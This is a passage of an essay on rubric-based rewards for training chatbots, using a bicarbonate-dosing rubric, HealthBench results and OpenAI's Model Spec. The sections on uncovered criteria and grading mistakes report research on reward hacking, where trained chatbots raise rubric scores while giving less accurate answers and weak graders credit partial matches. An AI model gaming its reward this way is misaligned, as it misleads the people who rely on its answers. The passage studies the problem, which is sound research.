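| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 4 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows each step of the calculation | Important | 3 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 3 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
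| Interprets the base deficit, a blood measurement | Optional | 2 | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | Pitfall | −1 if missing | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward without a veto** | | | | 4.3/5.3 = 0.81 | 3.6/5.3 = 0.68 |
| **Reward with a veto on essential failures** | | | | 0 | 0.68 |

Without a veto, the answer with ten times the right dose wins. The original points would rank the two answers the same way.

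The developers could give the correct dose more weight, and any weight above 1.7 would put B ahead of A. But for A to lose to an answer that contained only the correct dose, the weight would have to exceed 4.3, the combined weight of the other criteria. A weight that large could make one criterion a veto, but a rubric with several vetoes needs another method, because two criteria can't each outweigh all the others combined.

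### What a veto costs

Yu and colleagues veto answers that fail an essential criterion, and also answers that only partly meet two essential criteria. *CARE* (2026) sets the reward to zero when an answer violates any of its constraints against gaming the rubric. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels the credit for the other criteria and for a correct final answer.

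A veto increases the effect of grading mistakes on the score. Suppose the grading model wrongly rejects 3% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its mistakes are independent. If a rubric has five essential criteria, a perfect answer will get zero 14% of the time. With a weighted sum, one such mistake would lower the score by only a few points.

Vetoes can also leave the chatbot with little to learn from. The usual training method compares several answers to the same prompt, so if every answer gets zero, the chatbot learns nothing about quality from that prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which tested ways of combining the criteria in medical rubrics, reports a similar problem when each rubric becomes a single all-or-nothing test. In about two-thirds of the sets of answers, every answer received the same reward.

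That work provides stronger evidence against adding up separate criteria than in favour of strict vetoes. Adding up the criteria led to a score of 26.0 on the clinicians' criteria, while the full method, which rewrote the criteria into a few all-or-nothing groups, scored 36.8. But giving partial credit for each group worked about as well (36.3), as did having the grading model read the original list and give one overall score (36.7). These are average scores, so they could easily hide the benefit of a veto on a rare but dangerous mistake.

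### Who chooses the weights

In the bicarbonate rubric, mentioning the risk of correcting too quickly counts a fifth as much as the dose under the original points, which a language model chose, but nine-tenths as much under the training weights, which researchers chose. Doctors might be able to state better weights, since people in recent experiments knew their own weights fairly well.

The exact weights may not matter much for average performance. When Gunjal and colleagues removed labels such as "essential" and "important" from the criteria, the trained chatbot scored 38.8% on a medical test, compared with 37.2% with the labels. Reweighting the criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also made little difference. These results fit Dawes's argument that weighted sums often give similar rankings even when their weights are very different. Choosing which criteria deserve a veto probably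 matters more than choosing between weights of 0.7 and 0.9.

### Rubrics compared with overall scores

Gunjal and colleagues also compared chatbots trained with rubrics to chatbots trained with a single score from 1 to 10. They tested both on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that scores answers against criteria written by doctors.

| What the grading model used in training | Test score |
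|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The grading model read the whole rubric and then gave one score. In the main experiments, this generally worked better than adding up the weights of the rubric's criteria. Rubrics written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct.

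HealthBench may favour chatbots trained with rubrics because it uses rubrics itself. But rubric training also raised the score on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7% relative to training on the single score. The grading models also chose a doctor-approved answer over a deliberately altered version more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest models benefited most.

These comparisons don't show whether rubrics are better than human preferences, because a language model gave the overall scores. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They trained a chatbot with checklists drawn from users' instructions and compared the results with other methods, including reward models. Only the checklist method improved the chatbot on all five tests.

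### Criteria that nobody wrote down

A rubric doesn't reward answers for meeting a criterion it omits, or penalize them for violating it. To measure the consequences, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed.

| Edit to the answer | Points added up separately | Rewritten groups with named failures |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
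| Recommend an unnecessary, high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Under the original rubrics, a response lost no credit for recommending a needless test because no criterion ruled it out. In the rewritten version, each group of criteria included a failure that would cancel its credit, so recommending the test now lost credit. But a person or a model had to think of that kind of failure first.

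Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that language models given the rubric preferred the trained chatbot's answers, while those without it preferred the untrained chatbot's. The trained chatbot's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this mainly to failures that the rubrics didn't cover.

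*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the loss to adding up points, since regrouping the same medical criteria recovered about a third of it. Both explanations are probably partly right. For science questions, regrouping the criteria in their original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, while also rewriting them recovered 7.5. Rubric training doesn't always cause a loss. For writing tasks, training on summed points raised the corresponding score by 16 points.

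Examples can convey criteria that nobody has put into words. When the same team trained the medical chatbot to imitate sample answers instead, its score on the clinicians' criteria rose from 54.1 to 66.3. A good sample shows what to leave out as well as what to include. But imitation lowered a larger model's score on a difficult science test by 12 points.

### Discovering criteria while grading

People often don't know all their criteria before they see the answers. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine practitioners developing tests for a language model's outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also led them to change those criteria. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and some reinterpreted one they had already written. The researchers call this *criteria drift*.

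Nine people are too few to show how common the problem is, but there is reason to expect it, because a person can't easily write a rule against a mistake she has never imagined. Training makes this harder, since the chatbot's answers change as it learns. Mahmoud and colleagues cite researchers who argue that a rubric written before training can miss faults that appear only later.

Before settling on a rubric, developers can have people grade a varied set of answers, then review new answers during training. They should also have people regrade some of the early answers. If a person has discovered a criterion she held all along, her early grades contain mistakes. If she has changed her mind, those grades may have been accurate at the time but no longer describe what she wants. The grades look the same in both cases, so developers would have to ask her which happened.

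### How grading models misread criteria

Even a complete rubric leaves room for interpretation. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the grading models used in training with a panel of three stronger models. When a grading model credited the chatbot with newly meeting a criterion, they counted the credit as wrong if all three panel models disagreed. On medical questions, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grading model, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger grading model. The panel can also be wrong, but it agreed with human graders about as well as they agree with one another.

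The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three groups. The examples in the table are invented and use the bicarbonate rubric.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of what a criterion requires | 36.0% | The answer names the formula but never applies it |
| Treating something unstated as if it were stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends a small dose but never explains why |
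| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | The answer recommends "a cautious dose" instead of about 150 mEq |

The weak model made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. Better grading models should therefore reduce the problem, though they may not remove it.

Dividing a criterion into parts would prevent some of these mistakes, since about a third of all the wrong credits went to answers that met only one of two stated requirements. But if each part has its own points, an answer can still get credit for half of a rule that makes sense only as a whole. Developers can avoid this by checking the parts separately and giving credit only if the answer meets both.

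### The case for written rules

OpenAI publishes a long description of how its models should behave, called the *Model Spec*. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), it contains a small number of hard rules that users and developers can't override and a larger number of defaults that they can. The hard rules work like vetoes. For cases that no simple rule covers, the *Model Spec* lists considerations to balance without fixing their weights.

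OpenAI argues that written rules let people inside and outside the company see and criticise what it intends, and tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake. Writing down a tradeoff precisely also makes disagreements easier to resolve. More intelligent models still need rules, because intelligence doesn't determine which tradeoff people want. For instance, "be honest" doesn't settle whether a model may tell a white lie to be kind, but the Model Spec says it may not.

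The rules come with examples, often a good and a bad answer to a difficult prompt near the boundary. The rule identifies the relevant feature, so the learner is less likely to confuse it with something else, and the pair of answers shows where the boundary lies.

OpenAI also acknowledges that explicit rules can't cover everything that matters. Its models may have to communicate uncertainty, keep track of what a person wants over time, and avoid unpleasant surprises in situations nobody anticipated.

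### Where the instructions run out

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, avoiding harm, honesty (including transparency), support for people's own choices, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly apply.

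OpenAI has kept its firm safety boundaries but retired most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should instead adapt their style to what people prefer. This division makes sense in light of the experiments, because people can put a strict prohibition into words fairly easily but may recognise a style they like without being able to describe it.

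The revision is only modest evidence about the limits of rules, because it is a company's decision rather than an experiment. Some rules also become unnecessary for other reasons. For example, OpenAI once told its models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but newer models learn to do this during training. OpenAI is still exploring ways to teach the five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits current models don't fully follow the new version.

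In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the change is smaller than it looks, since the document still consists of principles and rules of action and is much like the previous version. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The people who taught a robot about graspable objects also started with clear examples, which left the boundary uncertain.

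Relying on judgment is also risky, because a model may act on a mistaken guess about what someone wants. The new text, which Mowshowitz quotes, warns against both this and following instructions too literally. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret sending it. But it should not act as if the user has already decided not to send it just because it predicts they will regret it.
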